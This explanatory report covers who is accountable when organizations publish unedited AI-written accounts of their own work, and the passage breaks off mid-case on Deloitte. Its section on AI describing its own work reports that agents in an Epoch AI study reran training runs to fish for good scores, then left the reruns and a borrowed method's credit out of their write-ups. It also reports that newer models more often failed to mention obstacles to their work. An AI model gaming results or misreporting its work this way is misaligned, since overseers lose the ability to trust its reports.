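# Editorial responsibility for unedited AI-written accounts of an organization's own work

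## What is an unedited AI account of an organization's own work?

An AI account is a text that an AI system writes about the research, products or conduct of the organization that publishes it. It may be a press release, a blog post, a summary of a study or a chapter of an official report. The system is usually a large language model, a program that writes by predicting likely next words from patterns in its training data. An account is unedited if the organization publishes it without changing the system's wording. Companies, laboratories, publishers and public bodies now publish such accounts. When an account is false, it is often unclear who should have caught the error and what the organization owes its readers.

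In a hypothetical case, a battery laboratory has finished a technical report on a new electrode coating. In 40 small test cells at 25 °C, the coating reduced capacity loss by 12% over 300 charging cycles. At 45 °C it made no difference, a result given on page 31. An employee gives the report to an AI system and asks for a 600-word blog post on why the work matters. The draft opens with "Our new coating makes batteries last 12% longer." The employee sends it to the communications office without reading it. The office assumes a colleague has checked it and publishes it that afternoon.

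The 12% figure is real, but the claim is broader than the study supports, an error called overgeneralization. Capacity loss is different from lifetime, small test cells are different from commercial batteries, and the claim omits the result at 45 °C. Overgeneralization can be harder to spot than an invented finding because a reader who looks up the 12% will find it in the report.

### From source document to search result

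Several people could have stopped the error. The scientists could have put the 45 °C result in the report's abstract, where it is hard to miss. The employee could have read the draft, or asked in the prompt for the limits of the finding as well as its importance. Shao (2025), in a commentary on AI errors, *New sources of inaccuracy?*, cites research suggesting that vague or conflicting prompts make fabricated content more likely.

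The company that supplies the AI system also has some control. EU law calls this company the provider and calls the laboratory the deployer, because the laboratory uses the system professionally. A provider can train its system to stay close to source documents and can filter the output, but it cannot know what happened in the laboratory's test cells.

Shao compares three safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese: the training data, the training process and the checking afterwards. Each has holes, and an error gets through where the holes line up. The laboratory controls only the checking, and Shao notes that checkers struggle with subtle errors because of budget, volume, ambiguity and context. A communications officer with a queue of releases and no background in electrochemistry has little reason to question "12% longer".

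Management decides whether anyone must stop to check a draft. Muck Rack (2026), which sells software to public relations departments, published a survey in January in which 51% of PR professionals reported a formal policy on AI use at work, up from 21% in 2024. Some 43% had received training. Ninety percent would be more comfortable with AI agents, systems that carry out whole tasks on their own, if a human had to approve the work. These figures show how common workplace rules are, but they show less about how a given draft is handled, since a formal policy may not require anyone to compare a text with its source.

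Somebody still decides to publish. Editorial responsibility means ultimate responsibility for that decision, held by a named person or body. In the battery case, the employee thought the communications office was responsible, while the office thought the employee had dealt with the matter. If the laboratory had named one person in advance, that person would at least have known it was their job to determine whether the account was true.

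The laboratory may also pay a distributor, or newswire, to send the text to newsrooms and websites. A distributor can query or refuse a release, but it is a weak check. *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the large newswires offer some editorial support but concentrate on distribution. A distributor may also supply the AI. PR Newswire sells a platform called Amplify that turns a single release into videos, blog posts and personalized pitches to journalists, so an error in the release can reappear in all of them. *How to spot fake AI-written press releases* (Waugh, 2025) describes another tool that suggests topics, writes the releases and emails them to reporters.

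After publication, the text passes to people and programs that the laboratory does not control. Cision (2026), the company behind PR Newswire, surveyed 1,899 journalists early in the year, and 66% said they rely on public relations material for story ideas. Journalists who get an idea from a release may still check it, but how often they do is uncertain. Everything-PR's *Media Originality Study* (2026), a small audit, followed ten announcements into 52 articles and found original reporting in only two. Everything-PR is a trade site and calls the sample a pilot, so the figure cannot be generalized to journalism as a whole.

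Search tools and chatbots are the other route. TMX Newsfile, a Canadian distributor, says AI systems use press releases both as training material and as sources for real-time answers. In PR Newswire's *57% of Comms Professionals Use AI to Craft Press Releases* (2025), the company's president likewise called releases "heavily cited" by language models. Both companies sell distribution, so they have an incentive to overstate its reach. But AI systems do draw on published text, and they can repeat falsehoods from it. Shao recalls that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. A chatbot asked about the coating could repeat "12% longer" in the same way, and would keep doing so from old copies after the laboratory had corrected its own page.

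### Unedited is not the same as unreviewed

An account is unedited if the organization published the system's wording unchanged, and unreviewed if no knowledgeable person checked whether its content is true. People tend to use the words interchangeably, but a text can be one without being the other. If the laboratory's lead chemist had compared every sentence of a more careful draft with the report, found nothing wrong and approved it word for word, the post would be unedited but thoroughly reviewed. If a copy editor had shortened the sentences and improved the headline of the faulty draft without opening the report, the post would be edited but unreviewed, and "12% longer" would still be in it.

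The word "knowledgeable" matters in this definition. The communications officer might have read the post twice for tone and legal risk and still not have reviewed it in the relevant sense, because nothing in the text itself reveals the missing result. Someone has to know the work or consult the source. (EU disclosure law attaches its own consequences to human review.)

The lack of review matters more for accountability than AI authorship does, although complaints about AI text often focus on authorship. A false claim in the battery post misleads readers whether a person or a machine wrote it.

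### Labels, disclaimers and corrections

An organization can attach three quite different notices to an AI account, and it is easy to offer one where readers needed another.

An AI label is a notice that an AI system generated or altered the text. On the battery post, it might read, "An AI system wrote this post." That label would be true whether or not the post contained errors, and readers would learn nothing about the coating from it.

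An accuracy disclaimer, such as "This post may contain mistakes," warns that a text may contain errors without identifying them. Chatbots carry similar warnings in small print. Because the warning is general, someone deciding whether to buy the coating would have to doubt the 12%, the 300 cycles and the name of the material equally.

A correction identifies a specific error and gives the right fact: "An earlier version of this post said that our coating makes batteries last 12% longer. In tests on small cells at 25 °C it reduced capacity loss by 12%; at 45 °C it had no effect." Somebody must have gone back to the report to write that. But an organization can add a label or a disclaimer to a thousand pages at once without reading any of them.

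A label or disclaimer that the organization adds after people have read the text is a post-hoc disclaimer. It comes too late to warn the first readers, and it does not tell those who return to the page which claim was false, so labels cannot replace a correction, however many the organization adds. An organization may use more than one notice, and a correction that also mentions the AI system's part in the error would be more informative than either notice alone.

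### Why accounts of one's own work are a special case

One reason to single out AI-written accounts of an organization's own work is that the organization has the facts needed to check them. When a chatbot misdescribes a stranger's research, the user may have no practical way to check. The laboratory, however, had the report, the raw data and the people who ran the tests, and a chemist could have found the error in minutes. Outsiders would find it harder to spot, particularly if the technical report is confidential.

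The organization also gains from errors that flatter it, and these can be published without any intention to deceive. Suppose an AI system overstated the laboratory's results as often as it understated them. Staff who skimmed the drafts would probably notice "the coating had no effect" and protest, while "12% longer" would look like good news. Most of the published errors would then flatter the laboratory, even though the system's errors were balanced. A light check by readers with a stake in the results can therefore make the bias worse, which is a reason to check drafts against the source.

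Finally, readers treat the organization as the first-hand source. A journalist who doubts a newspaper's version of the result will check the laboratory's website and find the post there.

Press offices had an incentive to exaggerate, and did so, long before language models. But a person who wrote a release by hand had to understand at least some of the work to describe it. An AI system can now produce a fluent, detailed account that reaches the public without anyone at the organization having understood or even read it. How often such accounts are wrong is a separate, empirical question.

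### How much corporate text AI writes

Press releases give the best available view of scale, because companies publish them in huge numbers in a few places. Liang and colleagues gathered up to 537,413 English-language releases from January 2022 to September 2024. They counted text as "LLM-assisted" if a large language model had generated it or substantially modified it, beyond fixing spelling and grammar. They did not try to classify single documents. Language models favour some words more than people do, so the researchers treated the whole collection as a blend of two vocabularies:

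frequency of a word = (1 − α) × its frequency in human text + α × its frequency in AI-assisted text

They then looked for the AI-assisted share, α, that best fitted the observed frequencies of all the words together. On test collections in which they knew the true share, the estimate was off by less than 3.3 percentage points.

| Distributor | Estimated share of AI-assisted sentences |
|---|---|
| Newswire | 24.3% in December 2023; 23.8% by September 2024 |
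| PR Newswire | 16.4% in December 2023; 16.5% by September 2024 |
| PRWeb | about 15% at its plateau (data end in January 2024) |

Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the method returned 2–3% on all three services. These were essentially false positives, and they give a rough idea of the noise in the later numbers. Public bodies showed a similar rise, to a slightly lower level. In press releases from United Nations country teams, the share rose from 3.1% in early 2023 to 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024. The paper's abstract overgeneralizes by giving "24% of corporate press releases" as the general finding, since only Newswire reaches that level in the platform-by-platform results.

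The plateau that Liang and colleagues saw in 2024 did not last, judging by a more recent count from Pangram Labs, a company that sells AI-detection software. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) reports that the share of PR Newswire releases containing some AI-generated text rose from 22% in August 2025 to 48% in June 2026. Pangram scanned 178,672 releases from a twelve-month period and flagged 34% of them. PR Newswire is the largest press-release service in the United States, and companies use it for disclosures that securities regulators require.

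The 48% is not directly comparable with the earlier 16.5%, because Liang and colleagues estimated a share of sentences, whereas Pangram counted every release with any AI text in it. The median flagged release was 52% AI-written. If the average was similar, AI wrote about a quarter of all the text in June, which is still a clear rise. Aerts also argues that the older word-frequency method overestimated AI use. If so, the real rise was steeper. Pangram has a commercial interest in AI text seeming common, but its software does not find it everywhere. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran the same detector on 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 and found AI text in about 9%, less than half the rate in press releases that August.

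The more telling figure for unedited accounts is the 15,205 releases that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated, 8.5% of all those it scanned. HelloNation, which produces marketing articles for local businesses, issued 2,198 of them, or about one in seven. In advertising, 41% of releases were fully AI-generated, compared with 7% in banking and financial services.

Surveys of people who write press releases give higher figures. PR Newswire found that 57% of communications professionals used AI for press releases in 2025, and that 70% of 1,016 did a year later (Everything-PR, *PR Newswire Press Release Report*, 2026). Someone who asks a chatbot for headline ideas counts as a user, even if the finished release contains no AI text.

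Liang and colleagues could not reliably detect AI text that people had heavily edited, so they regard their estimates as a lower bound. Detectors also mistake some human text for AI text and some AI text for human text, as Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) points out. A total can therefore be roughly right even if the detector misclassifies a particular release.

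An AI detector cannot identify unreviewed text, however accurate it is. The Pangram model that Pew Research Center used scores a page on its words alone, from 0 for fully human to 1 for fully AI-written. The battery post would get the same score whether the laboratory's chemist had checked it line by line and approved it unchanged or nobody had opened the file.

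## How often do AI-written accounts misstate research and results?

Estimates range from almost never to nearly always, depending on the AI system and what counts as an error. AI-written accounts rarely contradict a source outright, but they often claim more than it does. In one test of current systems, between 23% and 93% of the conclusions went further than the source. These figures come from experiments in which researchers compared AI text with its sources. Organizations have published the same kinds of errors, but those cases are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a rate.

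### Six kinds of error

The battery laboratory can supply an example of each kind, with a few details added to the case.

| Error | In the laboratory's records | In the AI account |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Only the laboratory has tested the coating. | "Independent tests confirmed the result." |
| Overgeneralization | The coating reduced capacity loss by 12% in small cells at 25 °C. | "Our coating makes batteries last 12% longer." |
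| Dropped limitation | The coating helped at 25 °C and made no difference at 45 °C. | "The coating reduced capacity loss by 12% at 25 °C." |
| Inflated novelty | The coating is a thinner version of one the laboratory already sells. | "This is an entirely new kind of coating." |
| Missing credit | A university group invented the method of applying it. | "We apply the coating in a single step." |
| Unreported failure | The first three batches cracked, and staff threw them away. | "We coated 40 cells and tested them." |

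A line-by-line comparison with the technical report would expose the invented tests, the claim about battery life and the boast about novelty. It would not show that the 45 °C result, the university group and the cracked batches were left out, because every sentence in those three drafts is true. To find omissions, a checker has to start from the report and look for what is missing from the draft. This won't reveal the missing cracked batches if nobody recorded them in the report.

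### Tests on current systems

The most detailed recent measurement is of overgeneralization. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. The paper calls a conclusion "smoothed" if the cited evidence supports part of it but the whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. For each conclusion, one AI agent collected supporting passages from the cited documents, and another looked for passages that limited or contradicted it. An AI judge then weighed the conclusion against both sets and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading), with 3 or more counted as materially misleading.

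The results below are for the largest of their four sets of questions.

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST (open research agent) | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open research agent) | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

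One conclusion with a score of 5 contained the claim that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem with uneven data, but the evidence showed only that the method eases it.

These percentages need to be adjusted downward, because a human annotator who scored a sample of 73 conclusions agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. At that rate, Claude Opus 5.5's 51.5% would fall to about a third, before adding any cases that the judge missed. The differences between systems are probably more reliable than the percentages themselves.

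Part of the cause is that the systems open few of the documents they cite. Luna opened 19% and Sonnet 5 opened 2%; for the rest they relied on search results. A laboratory that uploads its own report removes this problem, but the gain may be small. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave Sonnet 5 the full documents, the share of materially smoothed conclusions fell only from 61% to 51%. Instructions to match claims to the strength of the evidence lowered it to 44% without the documents and to 25% with them. The employee in the battery case supplied the report and asked why the work mattered, but did not include such instructions.

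AI-written accounts can understate the novelty of research as well as overstate it. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six leading systems whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions. The questions came from newly accepted conference papers that appeared after the models' training, so the right answer was no. When GPT-6 Astra had to reply yes or no, it judged 98% of the questions unstudied. In its ordinary answers, it said so plainly for only 8%, and usually hedged by describing earlier work as having mostly answered the question. Of 43 claims that a cited paper came close to answering the question, 34 overstated what the paper had done.

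An account with this error would undersell the laboratory's work, and staff would probably object. Using a more capable model may not fix the error. Across 22 models given identical papers, the more capable ones judged the questions more accurately but had a larger gap between their judgments and their ordinary answers (the correlation between capability and the gap was 0.81).

The evidence on invented facts conflicts. In *SciZoom* (2026), a benchmark for scientific summaries, human evaluators checked AI-written lists of papers' contributions and found 91.7% of the items fully supported and none wholly unsupported. When models condensed papers in stages, contradictions between the longer and shorter versions were at most 0.4%. But in *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of clinical trial summaries, unsupported claims were the worst of six problems. All three models regularly added claims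 that evaluators could not trace to the trial record, and often gave imprecise or wrong numbers.

The tasks may explain much of the difference. A list of contributions stays close to the paper's wording. A summary for patients has to explain the disease, the treatment and why the result matters. A trial record may contain none of this, so the model adds it. *Faithful by Design* found slightly more unsupported claims in the patient versions, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A blog post for the public is more like the patient summary than the list of contributions.

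### How Peters and Chin-Yee measured overgeneralization

The best-known figures come from an older study, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, published in Royal Society Open Science. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original texts, which came from leading journals such as Nature, Science and The Lancet. Of the summaries, 4,300 were of abstracts and 600 were of full medical articles.

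The researchers coded each text as having either a restricted or a generalized conclusion. A conclusion counted as generalized if it did any of three things:

- It described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective". Linguists call such a statement a generic.
- It used the present tense for a result. In an example from Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, "The treatment was effective in this study" became "The treatment is effective".
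- It recommended an action. One abstract supported the use of the Mediterranean diet in secondary prevention, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary recommended considering it as a preferred diet for patients with cardiovascular disease.

They then calculated a net rate for each model:

overgeneralization rate = (summaries with a generalized conclusion − originals with one) ÷ number of originals

Generalized conclusions appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and in 89 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's summaries of them, so the model's rate was (89 − 20) ÷ 100, or 69%. The table gives the rates on those abstracts for all ten models. A dash marks a combination the researchers did not test.

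| Model | Simple request | "Step by step" request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31% | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 48% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21% | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 17% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 19% | 4% |
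| Claude 2 | −1% | – | – |

Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion overall (odds ratio 1.90), although the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy in the prompt made it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one, but they did not test this. The calibration instructions that Singha Roy and colleagues used in 2026 had the opposite effect, but they were worded differently and given to different models, so it is hard to know which change mattered.

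The rates count broader conclusions, which are not necessarily false. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader conclusions were justified, and a change from "did not" to "does not" in a sentence about coffee and heartbeats may mislead nobody. Other changes matter more. One abstract reported that weekly dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's account described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and omitted the doses, the time limit and the result for body mass index.

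The researchers compared AI summaries with human ones using 100 medical articles that experts had already summarized for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to generalize. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. This is the source of the widely repeated claim that AI summaries are "nearly five times more likely" to overgeneralize, but the figure compares odds, not probabilities. If 20% of the experts' summaries had generalized, the same odds ratio would mean that about 55% of the AI summaries did, which is less than three times as many.

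The comparison also covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The human writers were specialists addressing other specialists, and Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press officers have stronger incentives to hype research.

More recent evidence suggests that the tendency persists. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated generics and other scientific conclusions more highly than laypeople or experts did. In free responses, ChatGPT-5 favoured generics for reporting science, while human respondents clearly disliked them. A model that favours generics could prefer "our coating extends battery life" to a sentence specifying the cells and temperature.

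### The trial at Science

For a year from December 2023, the press team of the journal Science tested ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot, by asking it to summarize forthcoming papers for journalists, a job that many organizations now give AI. The team published the results in September 2025, according to The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases* (2025). CASW's *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?* quotes the conclusion that ChatGPT Plus "did not meet SciPak's standards" (SciPak is the team's name for its press package).

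Ars Technica's report on the trial, *Science journalists find ChatGPT is bad at summarizing scientific papers*, says the summaries averaged 2.26 out of 5 for whether they could blend in with the team's own and 2.14 for whether they were compelling, on a scale starting at 1. The writers gave the lowest rating 30 times and the highest once. Their comments are more useful here than the scores. They found ChatGPT usually good at "transcribing" a simple paper but weak at "translating" it, which meant explaining its methods, limitations or wider implications. It had particular trouble with papers that reported several differing results.

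The scores measure how well a summary fits one team's style, not how often summaries contain errors, so a perfectly accurate summary could earn a 1. As Ars Technica pointed out, the writers were also assessing a tool that might threaten their jobs, and the team acknowledges in its paper that it could not account for human bias.

### When an AI system describes its own work

Every test so far began with a document that a checker could consult. When an AI agent runs experiments and writes them up itself, there may be no independent report to check its account against.

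The research group Epoch AI examined AI-written accounts of research in October 2026. Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* how the group gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialized chips. Each agent had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper it had not seen. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

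The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly and only for some measures, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described their methods in detail, although the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work the methods were based on.

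GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the human paper, scored higher with a partial version of the human method. Its account did not mention the method, although the model had searched for the method's name in the starting code. This is an unusually clear case of missing credit. Credit also became an issue in AI-written mathematics during 2026.

Owen and Bye observe that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so someone checking individual sentences might have approved them. The reviewers found the problems by reading the agents' working transcripts, which few communications offices would think to do. The test involved one task and a handful of agents, so it shows that capable systems make these errors but gives no useful estimate of how often.

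OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The finding is more credible than most companies' claims about their own products because OpenAI had little to gain from publicizing the weakness.

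Suppose the battery laboratory asked such an agent to analyse its test data and draft the post. If the file with the 45 °C results would not open, the agent might analyse the rest and describe the outcome without mentioning the missing data. The post would then look complete to the laboratory's own staff.

Epoch has also tested AI on its own office work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch tried six models on 11 tasks, including drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet do the jobs. In an update the next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that neither these two models nor four others met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

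### The human baseline

Exaggeration was common in press releases before AI wrote any of them. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, a study in the BMJ, compared 462 health-related press releases with the peer-reviewed papers behind them. Twenty leading British universities had issued the releases in 2011. The researchers looked for three kinds of exaggeration, each in the releases where it could arise:

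- 40% gave readers more direct or explicit advice than the paper did.
- 33% made a stronger causal claim than the paper, on the basis of a correlation.
- 36% of those about research on animals, cells or simulations overstated its relevance to people.

News stories were more likely to exaggerate when the press release did. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the related news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release had not. For exaggerated advice the figures were 58% and 17%, and for exaggerated relevance to people 86% and 10%. The study cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggerated news, but the releases came first, and journalists rely on them. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison with British research from 2014 and 2015 and found the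 association again.

Press releases with exaggerated advice were not clearly more likely to get news coverage. About 59% of them led to at least one news story, compared with 52% of releases without such advice, a difference that could be due to chance. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020), a follow-up by the same group, suggests that press offices can improve.

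### What AI adds

Sumner's 33–40% is not directly comparable with the 45% for ChatGPT-4o or the 11% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the studies counted different things. Peters and Chin-Yee counted even a change of tense as a generalization, while Sumner and colleagues looked for stronger advice, causal claims and inferences about people. Nobody has shown that a current AI system exaggerates more than a university press officer would with the same paper.

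AI makes errors more uniform. Sumner and colleagues found that the rate of exaggeration varied from 11% to 50% between universities, presumably because press officers and scientists had different habits. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a model's tendency to overgeneralize was stable when they repeated their tests. If hundreds of organizations draft posts with the same model, its bias is likely to appear in all of them, and readers who compare several accounts will be less likely to notice it.

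Unreported failures are also harder to detect when an AI agent does the work. A press officer in 2011 could exaggerate a study, but the scientists who had done the work knew what had gone wrong. The only record of an agent's failed run may be in a transcript that nobody reads, so there may be nobody in the organization who knows what happened.

But AI also makes some checking much cheaper. In a larger set of constructed questions, Zyskind had three models check their own claims about cited papers in a separate step, with the full text where it was available. They rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. A laboratory could cheaply run a similar check on every draft, and it might well catch "12% longer". It would not catch the cracked batches unless the checker had a record of them.

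## What has happened when organizations published AI summaries of their own work?

In the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, outsiders usually exposed the errors, and the organization usually took the material down without explaining how the errors came to be published. The organizations were a scientific publisher, a financial news company, a streaming service and a food company. A fifth case, a report that the consultancy Deloitte Australia wrote for a government department, went differently because the department had paid for the report and could demand money back.

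### Elsevier's questions and answers

In September 2024 the doctoral student Madison Williams-Hoffman published her first paper as lead author, in the Journal of Environmental Radioactivity. It examined fallout from British atomic bomb tests in the 1950s at the Montebello Islands, off Western Australia. In March 2025 she found that the journal's publisher, Elsevier, had added AI-written questions and answers directly below the abstract, according to Times Higher Education's *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* (2025).

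Elsevier had not told her about it. When Times Higher Education asked why nobody had checked the Q&As for accuracy, a spokeswoman replied that the company regularly tested generative AI "with human oversight". It is unclear from the spokeswoman's reported answer whether anyone had compared this Q&A with the paper.

According to the Q&A, the study rested on three measurements, but the real number was 51. The team had collected 11 seabed samples, split ten of them into 50 smaller batches to measure plutonium, and analysed the eleventh, from a bay well south of the test sites, as a control. The AI system had apparently confused the study's method with that of earlier research the paper cited. Three measurements could not have supported the conclusions, and Williams-Hoffman said she would "toss" any paper in her field that analysed so few samples.

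The error made the research look worse than it was. Staff tend to catch errors that make their own work look bad, but here the person with a reason to protest did not work for the company. Elsevier had the paper and a way to contact its authors, so it could easily have checked with them by email before publication.

Williams-Hoffman spotted the error herself, and it took several weeks and many messages to get it corrected. Elsevier then deleted the whole Q&A, again without telling her. She does not know how long the false figure was online, but the paper was only about six months old, when other researchers were especially likely to read and cite it. A colleague who studies bushfires reported similar mistakes in an AI summary of one of his papers, but the journal's editorial department never replied.

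The spokeswoman said Elsevier had removed the Q&As because a "short-lived test" was complete. She said the company had clearly marked them as AI-generated, invited users to rate the answers and linked to the sources so users could check them. The Q&A had an AI label from the start but still contained the wrong number. The links were more useful because a careful reader could have used them to find the error. But people read a summary largely to avoid reading the whole paper, and few would have counted the samples. Times Higher Education names nobody at Elsevier as responsible for publishing the Q&A.

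### Bloomberg's summaries of its own news

In January 2025 Bloomberg began putting three AI-written bullet points at the top of its news stories. *Bloomberg starts AI-generated news summaries* (Roush, 2025) reports that the company's subject experts evaluate these summaries to improve the language model's performance. Evaluating summaries to improve future ones is different from approving each one before readers see it.

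Some of the summaries contradicted the articles beneath them. On 26 March Bloomberg correctly reported that President Trump would announce tariffs on cars as soon as that day, but the AI summary gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. Another summary, on an article about the sale of steel mills, wrongly said that the United Steelworkers union opposed the mill owner's plans.

According to Price's *NY Times* (2025), a librarian's digest of a New York Times article from late March, Bloomberg had corrected at least three dozen AI summaries since the start of the year. The Washington Times (2025) searched Google and found at least 20 stories from which Bloomberg had removed the summary. The Washington Times article does not report who spotted the errors, and Bloomberg's own staff may have caught some of them.

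Bloomberg acted faster than Elsevier had, removing two summaries on tariffs the same week the articles appeared. It also posted notices on the affected stories. In one, Bloomberg said the summary had failed to attribute a statement about when tariffs would start. In another, it mentioned only an unspecified "inaccuracy", which made the notice more like an accuracy disclaimer than a correction.

In its defence, Bloomberg said that 99% of the summaries met its editorial standards. The other 1% could still be a lot of summaries, because Bloomberg publishes over 5,000 stories a day, according to the trade magazine InPublishing. If only 1,000 of those had an AI summary, ten a day would have fallen short, or more than 700 between the launch and the end of March. Some would have failed on style rather than accuracy, but the public record contains only a few dozen corrections and removals.

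Bloomberg also said that its journalists had "full control over whether a summary appears", before and after publication. Staff disputed this, telling the media newsletter Status that they could not stop the system from publishing errors (Darcy, 2025, *Bloomberg and the Bots*). Both accounts could be partly true if, for example, a reporter is allowed to remove a summary but has no time to read it before it appears.

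The disagreement affects who was accountable for errors. If the journalists had full control, they were responsible for every error they let through, but if they did not, Bloomberg was giving them a responsibility they could not carry out. In the coverage of the dispute, the company never named one person who answered for the summaries. Chris Collins, an executive, had promoted the feature when it launched, but an unnamed spokesperson defended it in March.

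### Amazon's recap of Fallout

In November 2025 Amazon announced Video Recaps, which use AI to summarize the previous season of a series on its streaming service, Prime Video. One of them covered the first season of Fallout, a drama set after a nuclear war. According to Amazon, the AI system analyses the plot, picks clips, adds dialogue, sound effects and music, and narrates the result in a synthetic voice. Amazon's description does not mention a person watching the finished recap.

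The recap placed the show's 2077 flashbacks in the 1950s, probably because their sets and costumes imitate that decade. It also misrepresented the end of the season, when a character called the Ghoul offers the heroine, Lucy, a chance to join him in looking for her father. The recap presented her choice as joining him or dying.

Anyone who had seen the series could have caught both errors in the few minutes it took to watch the recap. A critic quoted in The Independent's *Amazon removes AI recap from Fallout after mistakes*, who claimed to have edited or supervised dozens of recaps, said assistant editors usually make them during normal working hours. If so, Amazon already had access to people who could have checked this one at little cost.

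A viewer listed both errors on X on 24 November. GamesRadar+, an entertainment site, confirmed them in an article on 11 December. Amazon removed the recap the next day, according to TheWrap's *Amazon Puts Error-Riddled AI ‘Fallout’ Recap Back in the Vault*. That was 18 days after the viewer's post and five days before the second season began. Amazon may not have seen the post, but the timing suggests that press coverage had more effect than a viewer's complaint. Thurrott, a technology site, reports that the company also quietly removed its AI recaps of other shows.

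Amazon's announcement quoted a vice president of technology, Gérard Medioni, calling the feature "groundbreaking", but nobody from the company spoke publicly about its failure. Gizmodo asked Amazon for comment on two consecutive days and had received no answer when it published its report. Amazon had described the feature as a beta, a version still being tested, which may have warned some viewers to expect faults. It published no correction, so viewers of the recap had to learn from the press or other fans that the flashbacks took place in 2077.

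The harm was small, but viewers had good reason to trust the recap, because Amazon owned every episode and promoted the recap as preparation for the new season.

### Errors in product publicity

Few AI errors have been documented in ordinary product publicity, even though AI systems now write many press releases. One likely reason is that outsiders can rarely prove such an error. They would need to know both the facts about the product and that an AI system wrote the text, and the company usually controls that information. It is much easier to prove that a summary of a popular television series gives a wrong date than that a press release gives a wrong figure for battery life.

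In August 2026 the Japanese food company Ajinomoto posted a recipe picture on its official X account after editing it with generative AI. The editing had distorted the labels and lettering on the company's own products, and the case came to light because the errors were visible. After public criticism, Ajinomoto apologized and promised to prevent similar problems. It is unclear who approved the picture or how quickly the company responded.

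The Ajinomoto case involved a picture, not a written account, so it is only a rough parallel to a false press release. The source also needs some caution, because *Ajinomoto Apologizes for AI-Edited Image Distorting Product Labels* (2026) is an entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the entry's own summary is labelled "AI generated".

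### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients, such as pauses in their payments. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, mainly described the department's system, so it is less clearly a case of an organization describing its own work. But the letters that followed show in unusual detail how the report's errors went uncaught and who answered for them.

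On 1 July, before the report became final, an official at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sent Deloitte a list of 12 problems with the footnotes and references, according to emails the department later released. Nine concerned broken links, three concerned page numbers, and none concerned whether the cited works existed. Like the communications officer in the battery case, the official had not read the text to check whether it was true. Deloitte, which advises clients on AI and says that humans must always review AI output, had the main duty to check the report.

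Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors. A journalist put the first of them to the department on 22 August:

- The report cited two books by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist.
- It cited a journal article by Carolyn Adams that also appeared not to exist.
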